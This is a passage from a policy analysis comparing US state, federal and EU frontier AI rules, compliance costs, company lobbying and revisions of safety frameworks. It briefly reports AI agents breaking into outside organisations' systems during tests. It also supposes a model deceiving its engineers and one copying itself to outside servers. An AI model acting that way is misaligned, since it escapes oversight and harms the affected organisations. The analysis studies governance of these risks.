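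None of these asks for a floor however strong the federal law is, as Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would set.

A company could describe any of these proposals as an end to the patchwork, but they would have different effects on Illinois's annual audit. OpenAI's blueprint would replace it with a similar federal audit. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework, and an outside evaluator would publish a judgment of the risks its models pose. The evaluator would not have to audit whether the developer had followed its framework, and could find a model dangerous even if the developer had. The coalition's pause could suspend the Illinois audit without replacing it.

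### Donations and the RAISE Act's author

OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign against the law's author, Alex Bores. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network then spent $8 million to help defeat Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026.

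Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't show what OpenAI's policy is. Still, lawmakers in other states could reasonably have concluded that writing a frontier AI law would attract well-funded opponents, even if OpenAI later praised the law.

Money alone doesn't explain Bores's defeat, although Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe him in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* as "buried by Big Tech's coffers". Public First, a network that Anthropic and Amodei help to fund, spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what its rival, Leading the Future, spent against him. Anthropic's spending fits its public support for stricter rules.

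Political spending is also weak evidence of which national standard a donor wants. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis of campaign records, which found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. Donating to a likely winner may buy goodwill, but it doesn't show whether the donor would accept an annual audit or a 72-hour deadline.

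### After the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's requests changed after AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to add requirements to SB 53. OpenAI wanted developers to promptly notify an organization if a model bypassed the organization's security without permission during development or evaluation and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

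The June blueprint proposed incident reports only for deployed models, so it might not have covered agents that escaped from a test. The August request filled part of that gap. It is fairly strong evidence of a change in position, because the new duty would apply to OpenAI itself and cover the kind of incident that had just embarrassed it.

OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills in September is weaker evidence. One regulates AI auditors, another companies that make synthetic DNA, and a third sets up a process for approving organizations that assess AI risks. Only the fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, would directly regulate products like OpenAI's. Newsom had also already signed two of the four the day before the endorsement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

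Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills earlier and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the company's wider call for federal rules to its agents going rogue. Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. He may have changed his mind about regulation or noticed that AI money had become unpopular with voters.

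Anthropic's shift came before it disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, as a reason for tougher rules. But like the state laws, the June framework counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, so it might not have required Anthropic to report that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

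### Is harmonization a way to weaken the rules?

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds calls OpenAI's 2025 letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to have the lightest of several rules apply. Whatever the letter's motive, the description fits its effect, because it would have let a developer choose a confidential testing agreement over a public framework that the state could enforce.

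OpenAI replies that duplicate rules take resources away from safety and that federal experts can examine models more thoroughly than states can. Lehane also wrote in September that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". The 2026 blueprint supports this reply better than the letter does, because it would require audits and government evaluations that California does not require. The blueprint also rejects blanket safe harbors from liability.

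The suspicion is still partly justified in the blueprint's case, because states could no longer regulate the same risks once Congress had acted. A company that later wanted weaker rules would have to persuade only the federal government. Anthropic's conditions would make it harder for Congress to replace state laws with a weak federal one, but neither company's proposal would return authority to the states if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal law.

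A company that cared only about consistency could offer to make the strictest state rule on each subject the national rule. OpenAI's blueprint comes close to doing this for audits, which only Illinois requires. But the blueprint sets no deadline for incident reports, and Anthropic's framework uses California's deadline instead of New York's shorter one.

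## What overlapping rules cost

People who complain about a patchwork of laws assume that complying with several costs a company much more than complying with one. The extra cost depends on how much work the company has to repeat. There appears to be no published estimate of this for frontier developers, so the available figures need careful reading.

### How to estimate the cost of a rule

Governments usually estimate paperwork costs with the standard cost model. The European Commission's *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'* applies this formula to each task a law requires and adds up the results:

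cost = hours × hourly wage × times per year × number of firms

Suppose a summary of the risks from internal use takes 50 hours to write at $150 an hour, and five developers each submit four summaries a year. Complying would cost the five developers a total of 50 × $150 × 4 × 5 = $150,000 a year.

The model also counts work as a burden only if firms would not do it without the law. If a developer would have done 80% of the work on its framework anyway, only the other 20% counts. This matters for frontier developers because they published safety documents before any law required them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written before the Assembly's vote, quotes Anthropic as saying that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

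That percentage is usually a guess. The European Commission (2009) sets it by expert judgment or from interviews with businesses, and businesses that dislike a rule have a reason to understate what they would do without it. The percentage can also change. In the same letter, Anthropic warned that without SB 53, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. If so, the law will cost developers more over time because it will keep them doing work they would have dropped, and the higher cost will be a sign that the law is working.

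A company might publish a safety framework without being told to, which reduces the added cost of a rule requiring one. But it wouldn't send the same summary to three state agencies unless it had to, so voluntary work hardly reduces the extra cost of having several rules.

### An invented developer under four regimes

The extra cost of having several rules is the difference between two totals:

duplication = sum of the costs of complying with each regime − cost of one program that meets them all

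The numbers in this example are invented. A large developer sells its models in California, New York, Illinois and the EU in 2028, when the Illinois audit begins. It has signed the Code of Practice, has two incidents that it must report in all four places, and pays its staff and outside auditors $150 an hour each.

| Hours per year | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Four separate efforts | One program |
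|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and model reports | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,200 |
| Internal-use summaries | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 600 | 200 |
| Incident reports | 40 | 40 | 40 | 300 | 420 | 300 |
| Audit and outside evaluation | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Total | 1,240 | 1,240 | 2,740 | 3,800 | 9,020 | 5,100 |

If the developer treats each regime as a separate project, it spends 9,020 hours on work that would take 5,100 hours under a single program. The 3,920 duplicated hours cost $588,000 a year.

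If the developer writes one framework and one set of model reports for all four regimes, but still prepares separate summaries and incident reports and hires separate outside teams, its total falls to 6,220 hours. The duplication falls to 1,120 hours, or $168,000, which is about 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. More than half of the remaining duplication comes from the audit and the evaluation, and only 120 hours come from incident reports.

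Even the audit line may contain no duplication, because the Illinois audit checks whether a company complies with the law, while the EU evaluation tests what a model can do. The example assumes that one outside team could do both in 2,400 hours, because both start with the same documents and interviews. If they share no work, a single program would also need 3,000 hours for them, and the duplication would fall to 520 hours. The audit would still be expensive, but the expense would come from requiring an audit at all.

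The same distinction applies to claims about what preemption would save. Suppose Congress replaced the three state laws with one federal law that kept all their duties. The developer, which already uses one framework, would no longer have to prepare two sets of internal-use summaries and two sets of incident reports, saving 480 hours worth $72,000. If the federal law also dropped the audit, the developer would save another $225,000. Counting both savings as the cost of the patchwork is misleading, because the second comes from removing a duty rather than from removing overlap.

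The hours are invented, but the pattern fits the legal texts compared earlier. Crowell & Moring write that the three states "have effectively created a national compliance standard", but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the New York law "another unique state standard", partly because of its 72-hour deadline. Crowell & Moring's description fits the framework, while the other fits incident reporting, a much smaller part of the work.

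### Estimates for frontier developers

California's official estimates cover SB 53's cost to the state. In August 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) examined the July version of the bill, which required incident reports to the Attorney General and audits from 2030. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants.

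The September amendments to SB 53 dropped the audits and gave the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature analysis estimated that office's costs in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, plus possibly significant one-time costs for computer systems. The Department of Technology's annual review of definitions might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars more. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the September bill but repeats the Justice Department's figures for the July version, so the $2 million it cites does not apply to the amended bill.

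None of these figures shows what developers pay. The amount a state spends reading reports is not a reliable guide to how many hours companies spent writing them. There seems to be no official estimate of developers' costs under any of the three state laws.

The closest official estimate is for a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use, would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions about security and test results. The department estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that would cost $500,000 a year.

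In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. He reports that three trade groups, including CCIA, thought the official number was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company, more than the official hours imply for the whole industry. The rule covered only reporting to the government, so even a correct figure would leave out the cost of public frameworks and audits.

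Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with this rule and two California privacy rules. The table shows the hours per company in the first year.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
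| Federal reports on frontier models | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted higher costs than officials did. His numbers don't fully support this, because ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule is lower than the official one, and its ranges for both California rules start below the official figures. Claude's estimate for the federal rule is four times ChatGPT's. None of the chatbots' answers are based on company time records, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic".

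Using the same method for New York's law, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, reports estimates that compliance would take a frontier developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost roughly $160,000 to $420,000.

These are the only published estimates of hours found for any of the three state laws, but they are for an early version of New York's. Unlike the final law, that version required outside audits and employee protections but not transparency reports or internal-use summaries, so complying with the final law could take more or less time than he estimated.

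*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) says that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and cites a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues for the figure. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the same percentage as an addition to development costs, along with a maximum of €400,000 for some systems and models.

Neither figure suits frontier developers. The 2021 study appeared three years before the EU adopted the Act, and before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. The two figures also differ greatly at this scale. For a model that costs €1 billion to develop, 17% would be €170 million, while €400,000 would be 0.04%. A developer could hire hundreds of people for €170 million a year, far more than anyone would need to write a framework and report incidents.

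Any savings from the Digital Omnibus say little about the cost of frontier rules, because it left the duties of general-purpose model providers unchanged.

### Figures borrowed from privacy law

Some of the largest cost estimates in debates about state AI laws come from privacy law, which covers many more firms. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the first-year cost would be $354 million. At the same hours and wages, 15 frontier developers would pay about $100,000 in total.

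The cost per firm doesn't transfer either. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires rarer and better-paid staff than describing how a shop uses its customers' addresses. A frontier developer probably spends much more than $6,768, even though the whole industry spends far less than $354 million.

Estimates of the cost of fifty different privacy laws, such as the one the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation published in 2022, are also an imperfect guide to the cost of overlapping AI transparency rules. A new privacy law can force a company to change its product for one state, because it may have to treat customers' data differently depending on where they live. A frontier framework describes a model that is usually the same everywhere. If a fourth state adopted California's wording, the company would have another recipient and perhaps another form to deal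 with, but it would not have to build another version of the model.

Cost estimates for privacy rules also rely on averages, which make little sense for the few companies that develop frontier models. *Questions Answers SCM*, a guide to the standard cost model, describes calculating costs for a "typical firm". That works reasonably well for 52,326 businesses. But among five or ten frontier developers, one might release a model every month and another once a year, so a single company could change the average a lot.

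Rinehart's estimate that California's risk assessments will cost $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years looks about ten times too high. The official figures he starts from are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year afterward, which add up to less than $800 million over ten years.

### Costs that hourly estimates miss

The standard cost model counts the time people spend on forms. The UK government's *Technical Annex*, which uses the model, excludes second-order effects such as changes in how businesses behave. Some of those effects could cost a frontier developer more than filling in the forms.

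The people who understand an incident best are also the people who have to stop it. Suppose an AI model has been deceiving its engineers, and three of them know its monitoring system well enough to find out how. If each spends five hours answering lawyers' questions for four different reports, their 15 hours cost $2,250 at the cost model's rate of $150 an hour. The more serious problem is that containing the AI model takes longer. A developer can reduce this delay by filing a short first report and amending it later, which the state laws allow.

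Delaying a release can be even more expensive. If a new model would add $100 million a year to a company's revenue, each week of delay costs almost $2 million, more than double the $765,000 that the hypothetical developer would spend on its entire compliance program. But the state laws don't require anyone to approve a release, so having to comply with three of them doesn't add waiting periods. The most likely source of delay is the EU Code's outside evaluation, which a developer would face even without the state laws.

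Legal uncertainty grows with the number of authorities that can interpret the same words. A developer that breaks one promise in a shared framework could face lawsuits in three states. In the California Legislature analysis, three business groups objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. SB 53's penalties depend on how severe the violation is, so a court probably wouldn't impose the maximum for a missing date, but developers would still pay lawyers to check for such errors.

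The same groups warned that thieves or foreign governments might steal the internal-use summaries from the state. That risk grows with each state that requires the summaries, because an attacker needs to break into only the least secure agency that holds a copy. This risk may be the best argument for a single filing system, but none of the estimates include it.

Regulators also duplicate one another's work. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois agency must publish its own report with anonymized information about incidents. California's agency must do the same. Each state also needs its own secure computer system and staff who can understand what developers send.

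Developers pay for some of this directly. New York charges them for its office, and Illinois also collects fees, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. In the earlier example of a $10 million New York office, five developers splitting the cost equally would each pay $2 million, about twelve times the $168,000 of duplicated work in the invented example. A developer worried about the cost of overlap might therefore gain more from states sharing staff than from a common incident form.

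### What a second regulator adds

Some duplication is worthwhile because regulators make mistakes. If three state agencies each had an independent 70% chance of noticing a warning sign in a developer's summary, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% for a single agency.

The agencies' chances of finding the warning sign are not independent, because they would all read nearly the same document. If the developer left the sign out, none of them could find it. A third copy of a summary therefore adds less than it would if the chances were independent, and it adds nothing if the agency has nobody qualified to read it.

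An auditor or outside evaluator is more likely to catch what an agency missed, because they see different evidence, either the company's unredacted records or the model itself. But audits and outside evaluations are also the expensive parts of the example.

How much an audit protects people depends on what it measures and who does it. Keith reports that at the December panel, CCIA's Matt Schruers said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested using standards from bodies like the International Organization for Standardization. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia raised the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois state representative Daniel Didech was confident that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Nobody yet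 knows what these firms will charge, and their fees could affect the cost of the Illinois law more than all its paperwork combined.

A second regulator can also act if the first one fails to. California's Attorney General might lack the staff to sue a developer that ignored its framework, or might decide other cases matter more. New York's Attorney General could sue over the same broken promise once the RAISE Act takes effect. This protection adds little work in most years, because a state that doesn't have to step in mainly receives documents the developer has already written for someone else.

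In the invented example, the $168,000 of duplication would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by about one in 6,000, not counting any lives saved. Nobody can measure a change that small, but the required benefit is low enough that the cost of duplicate paperwork is a weak reason to remove a regulator that does its job. The cost is still a good reason to let that regulator accept a document written for another state.

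## Whether developers seek the lightest rule or apply the strictest everywhere

One theory predicts that companies facing rules that differ between jurisdictions will seek the lightest, and another predicts that they will apply the strictest everywhere. In the invented example, one compliance program for all four regimes would cost a large developer $765,000 a year. Few companies would rearrange their business to save that amount, though avoiding a delayed release or a lawsuit could be worth far more.

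### Two theories and the conditions they need

In regulatory arbitrage, a company moves or restructures so that a lighter rule applies to it. Shipowners do this when they register vessels in countries with lax safety rules. Governments may then loosen their own rules to compete for the business. Arbitrage works only if the rule applies because of something the company can move cheaply, such as a registered office, and the company can keep its customers after the move.

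The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern in the 1990s and called it the California effect. California limited car emissions more strictly than other states did, carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling there, and other states later adopted similar limits. Companies that already meet a strict rule also have a reason to want their rivals to face it.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, uses the term "Brussels effect" to describe companies applying the European Union's strict rules everywhere. She argues that this requires a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, a government willing to set strict ones, and regulation of something that cannot move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it too expensive to make separate versions of their product.

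Frontier AI rules meet the condition about targets fairly well, because most of the duties depend on where a developer's customers are. The EU's duties apply to models that a company offers on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would still have duties in New York unless it stopped operating its models there.

Whether it costs too much to comply separately in each jurisdiction depends on the duty. A model's weights are usually the same everywhere, so a developer that protects them well enough for the EU has protected them for California too. Documents are easier to tailor, since a company can send a long confidential report to EU regulators and post a short one on its website.

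Developers can also easily set different launch dates for different markets. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and the EU Code's outside evaluation adds four weeks. Delaying the launch only in the EU would cost about $1.5 million, while delaying it everywhere would cost $7.7 million. Both theories could therefore be right about different duties. A developer might secure and test its models to the strictest standard everywhere, but tailor its documents and launch dates to each market.

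### Ways around a duty

| What a developer could do | What limits it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Train with less compute | The EU's lower threshold, and the Commission's power to label smaller models | Models at or below 10^26 operations escape the state laws' main duties |
| Keep revenue at or below $500 million | The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue test, if enacted | A well-funded laboratory with few sales has only the lighter state duties |
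| Distill a large model into a small one | The Commission's power to label smaller models | The small model probably falls outside all three state laws |
| Split the company into affiliates | All three states count affiliates' revenue | Very little under state law |
| Delay or withhold a release in one market | Only the lost sales | No law requires a company to sell everywhere |
| Use a model internally before releasing it | State frameworks and risk summaries cover internal use | No public report on the model until deployment |
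| Choose which regulator hears first | Each regulator's own deadline | Up to 12 days between New York and California |

Better training methods make it easier to stay under a compute threshold. In April, Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods can match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. With an improvement that large, a developer could rebuild a model that took 3×10^26 operations using less than 3×10^25. The new model would fall outside the American definition but could still exceed the European threshold.

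However, Meta's claim is not evidence of avoidance. The company describes its new model, Muse Spark, as the first step on a "scaling ladder" toward larger ones. A developer competing to have the best model will usually use its savings to make the model more capable.

Distillation is a more practical way around the threshold. xAI (2026) describes it as highly effective at quickly reproducing advanced capabilities with far less compute. xAI is worried about outsiders copying its models, but a developer could also distill its own model and sell only the smaller copy. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the legal definitions of a covered model to decide what it covers. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no legal compute threshold, so it could cover a dangerous small model, but only voluntarily.

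California's transparency rules partly cover models used inside a company. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so a company could use one in-house for months before the public learned anything about its risks. But the developer's framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before extensive internal use, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). The state also receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

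The companies' own rules are looser for internal use than for public release. Suppose a Google model could help a novice make a pathogen. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google would have to reduce that risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. It could let employees use the model before then, but would still have to judge that the weights were adequately protected. The looser rule is reasonable for misuse, because a company knows who its employees are. It would be much less reasonable for a model that might escape human control, and for that risk Google's review does cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

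A developer probably gains little by choosing which regulator to notify first. xAI promises to give the relevant authorities "a copy of the incident report" within their deadlines, which suggests that they will all receive the same report. A company could still notify New York on the third day and California on the fifteenth, but New York's office can share the report in the meantime.

### Who signed the EU's Code

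On 1 August 2025, the European Commission named 26 companies that had signed the Code of Practice, as Kroet (2025) reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) listed 27 signatories as of December, and the European Commission's list of September 2026 has 21. No major frontier developer dropped off between the two lists, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral are on both.

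Google signed the EU's Code of Practice while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Decoder quotes its complaint that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions are "clearly over-reach". If xAI had been looking for the lightest safety rules, it would have rejected this chapter first, since it contains the Code's heaviest safety duties. Copyright may simply have mattered more to the company, because those rules affect which data it can train on.

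Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence for either theory, because it can reduce a company's burden. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. So a company that wanted only the easiest way to comply might well sign.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance with the AI Act by other means, which could take more work. Its refusal shows that access to the European market is not enough to make every large developer accept the Code. Meta can still sign, since the European Commission set no deadline.

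### One framework or two

All five developers publish a safety framework, but they differ in how they connect it to the law.

| Developer | EU Code | Latest framework | Separate voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Frontier Compliance Framework, first published December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Signed | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework |
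| Google | Signed | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Apparently none |
| Meta | Refused | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Apparently none |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | Apparently none |

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says it will use the plan for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

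OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with a single document that serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Its California disclosure therefore covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code requires it to assess and SB 53 does not, although OpenAI calls that part of its approach exploratory.

The Brussels effect predicts that developers will use a single document for both regimes. But a developer that also keeps a separate voluntary policy has another way around the law, because it can put its stricter promises there. Suppose the voluntary policy promises to stop training any model that can copy itself to outside servers, while the compliance framework promises only to assess that risk. If the developer keeps training such a model, it has probably not broken its SB 53 framework. California might still have a case if the developer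 had made misleading public statements about the risk, but that would be harder to prove than a broken promise.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) described those commitments as legally binding under SB 53. Three and a half months later, OpenAI published a separate compliance document, which it now uses instead of the Preparedness Framework as its SB 53 framework. The timing doesn't show why OpenAI separated the two documents, but a future complaint based only on the Preparedness Framework would be weaker.

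The best argument for two documents is that a company may promise more when it cannot be sued for falling short. If every commitment had to go into one enforceable document, that document could be shorter and vaguer. The argument against two documents is that readers may rely on promises that no one can enforce. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one framework.

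Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post announcing its new framework, mentions no law. Meta added loss of control to the risks it assesses and promised reports on its models' test results, its reasons for releasing the models and any remaining limitations. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of test results, so only part of that promise goes beyond the law.

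### Did the frameworks become stricter?

xAI's two latest versions show why copying a strict regime's vocabulary is not the same as becoming stricter. xAI (2025) wrote its December framework around SB 53, quoting the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The June 2026 version takes its four main risks from the EU Code, including harmful manipulation. xAI also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and a security goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers.

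But xAI removed its clearest numerical limits. In December, it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on an honesty test. The honesty limit was lenient, but outsiders could check it because it used a public benchmark. They had to trust xAI's report of the biology and chemistry result, which came from an internal benchmark. In June, xAI's criteria for accepting a risk contained no numbers, and a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a numerical limit.

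*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) looked for such changes in the safety frameworks of twelve developers. It traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each became stronger, weaker or disappeared. Among changes to existing commitments that altered what a company had promised, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The table gives the counts for four revisions in 2026.

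| Revised document | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google's framework | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta's framework | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI's framework | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These numbers don't match the companies' public positions. Meta refused to sign the Code but added the most commitments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and lobbies for stricter rules, yet it loosened or moved the most commitments in its voluntary policy. It moved some of these, on security audits, to its compliance framework, where SB 53 can apply to them.

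Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly", but that is true only of practices in the framework the law covers. Zhu also checked whether the company's explanation of the revision made clear each of the 86 changes to its voluntary policy. For 58 of them it did not, and for 27 of those it contained no hint of the change. Anthropic published a long explanation of why it had loosened its commitments, so the change of direction was public even though many details were not.

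xAI published no explanation of its June revision, according to Zhu. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Whether xAI broke this rule depends on its revenue and on what counts as material, which the law doesn't define.

Changes did not become easier to spot after SB 53 took effect. Excluding revisions with no explanation, companies' explanations failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after. Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from eight revisions. He also counts a minor edit the same as the loss of a central promise, and AI models did much of the coding, which no second person checked independently. His counts are better evidence that frameworks keep changing than that any law strengthened or weakened them.

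The Code is a more plausible influence on some specific changes. In April, Google raised its recommended security level for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, to protect them from insiders and non-state attackers, whom the Code requires signatories to guard against. Google, OpenAI and xAI also now describe a formal "risk acceptance determination", a term from the Code. Google may have had other reasons to improve security, such as the value of its models to thieves, but the three companies' shared wording is hard to explain without the Code.

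### Models withheld from Europe

Meta is the clearest case of a developer treating Europe differently. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. When the model came out that September, its license excluded people and companies based in the EU.

Meta's case shows that a large developer will give up part of a market rather than apply that market's rules everywhere, at least when the rules affect how it trains its model. It doesn't show that safety duties drive models out of Europe, because the dispute was mainly about whether European privacy law allowed Meta to train on users' posts, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. A duty to publish a safety framework costs much less to meet, so it gives a company far less reason to leave.

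Companies' stated reasons for a delay also need checking. A developer might blame regulation when it postponed a launch because it lacked computing power or had not translated its product. Its explanation would be more credible if it had promptly offered the same model in countries with similar languages and demand but lighter rules, such as Switzerland.

### Five developers over one year

Meta's refusal shows that major developers do not all have to accept Europe's preferred way of complying, and OpenAI's joint document shows that California and the EU do not require separate documents. But five companies are too few to estimate how often developers avoid rules. If two of five randomly chosen companies avoided a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the share across the industry would run from about 5% to 85%. These five were also not chosen randomly. They are the largest and most closely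 watched developers, which makes them less likely to avoid rules in obvious ways.

It is even harder to tell what caused any change. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems that summer, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. Throughout this period, all five developers were also competing to release better models. No comparable group of companies avoided both the new rules and these other pressures, so nobody can say how the frameworks would have changed without the laws.

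The first year was also an easy test, because the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect and the Commission could not impose fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August. A company that signs a code while enforcement is distant may behave differently once it can be fined 3% of its turnover.

Training compute would provide a better test of avoidance. If many developers stopped at 9×10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, that would be strong evidence that they were avoiding the rules. CSIS counts around fifteen models between the European and American thresholds, but this is not strong evidence of avoidance because developers pass through that range on the way to larger models. Economists detect tax avoidance by looking for a similar cluster of people who report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. This is harder to do for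 AI because many developers keep their training compute secret, whereas tax agencies record everyone's income.

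## Precedents for accepting another regulator's rules

A developer can write one safety framework for every market but will still answer to several regulators unless they agree to rely on one another. No frontier AI regulator appears to have agreed to this yet. Regulators of securities, personal data and manufactured goods have been trying such agreements for decades, with mixed results.

Most arrangements for accepting another regulator's rules in financial services are not treaties. Foster (2024), in *The Magnificent Seven*, distinguishes unilateral decisions, in which a government accepts a foreign regime under its own law, from mutual agreements under international law. He finds few mutual agreements in the sector, whereas the EU has made unilateral equivalence decisions for 39 countries. California's clause on federal incident reporting is also unilateral.

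| Arrangement | What a regulator accepts | Test | Time to agree | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Canada disclosure system | The other country's prospectuses and annual reports | Similar protection for investors | 1985 to 1991 | Either side changes its rules |
| US substituted compliance for swap dealers | Compliance with many home-country rules | Comparable and equally comprehensive rules | 2010 law, 2013 decisions | The US regulator withdraws its decision |
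| EU–US clearing-house deal | Compliance with most home-country rules | Comparable results, plus conditions | More than three years, to 2016 | Either side withdraws its decision |
| EU data adequacy decisions for the US | Privacy protection at certified US companies | "Essentially equivalent" protection | About two years for the first, three for the latest | The Commission repeals the decision or a court annuls it |
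| EU–US agreement of 1998 | Product tests and factory inspections | Competent testers; for medicines, equivalent inspectorates | Talks from 1994, in force December 1998 | Either side suspends a sector or leaves |
| US cyber-incident statute of 2022 | A report to another federal agency | Similar content and timing | Not yet in operation | The agencies end their agreement |

### Canadian prospectuses in the United States

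The US–Canada Multijurisdictional Disclosure System is the closest match to the frontier AI laws, because it concerns documents that companies publish about themselves. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public normally files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and answers its questions. Since 1991, large Canadian companies have instead been able to file the prospectus they wrote under Canadian rules, with an American cover form, and the SEC generally leaves the review to the Canadian regulator.

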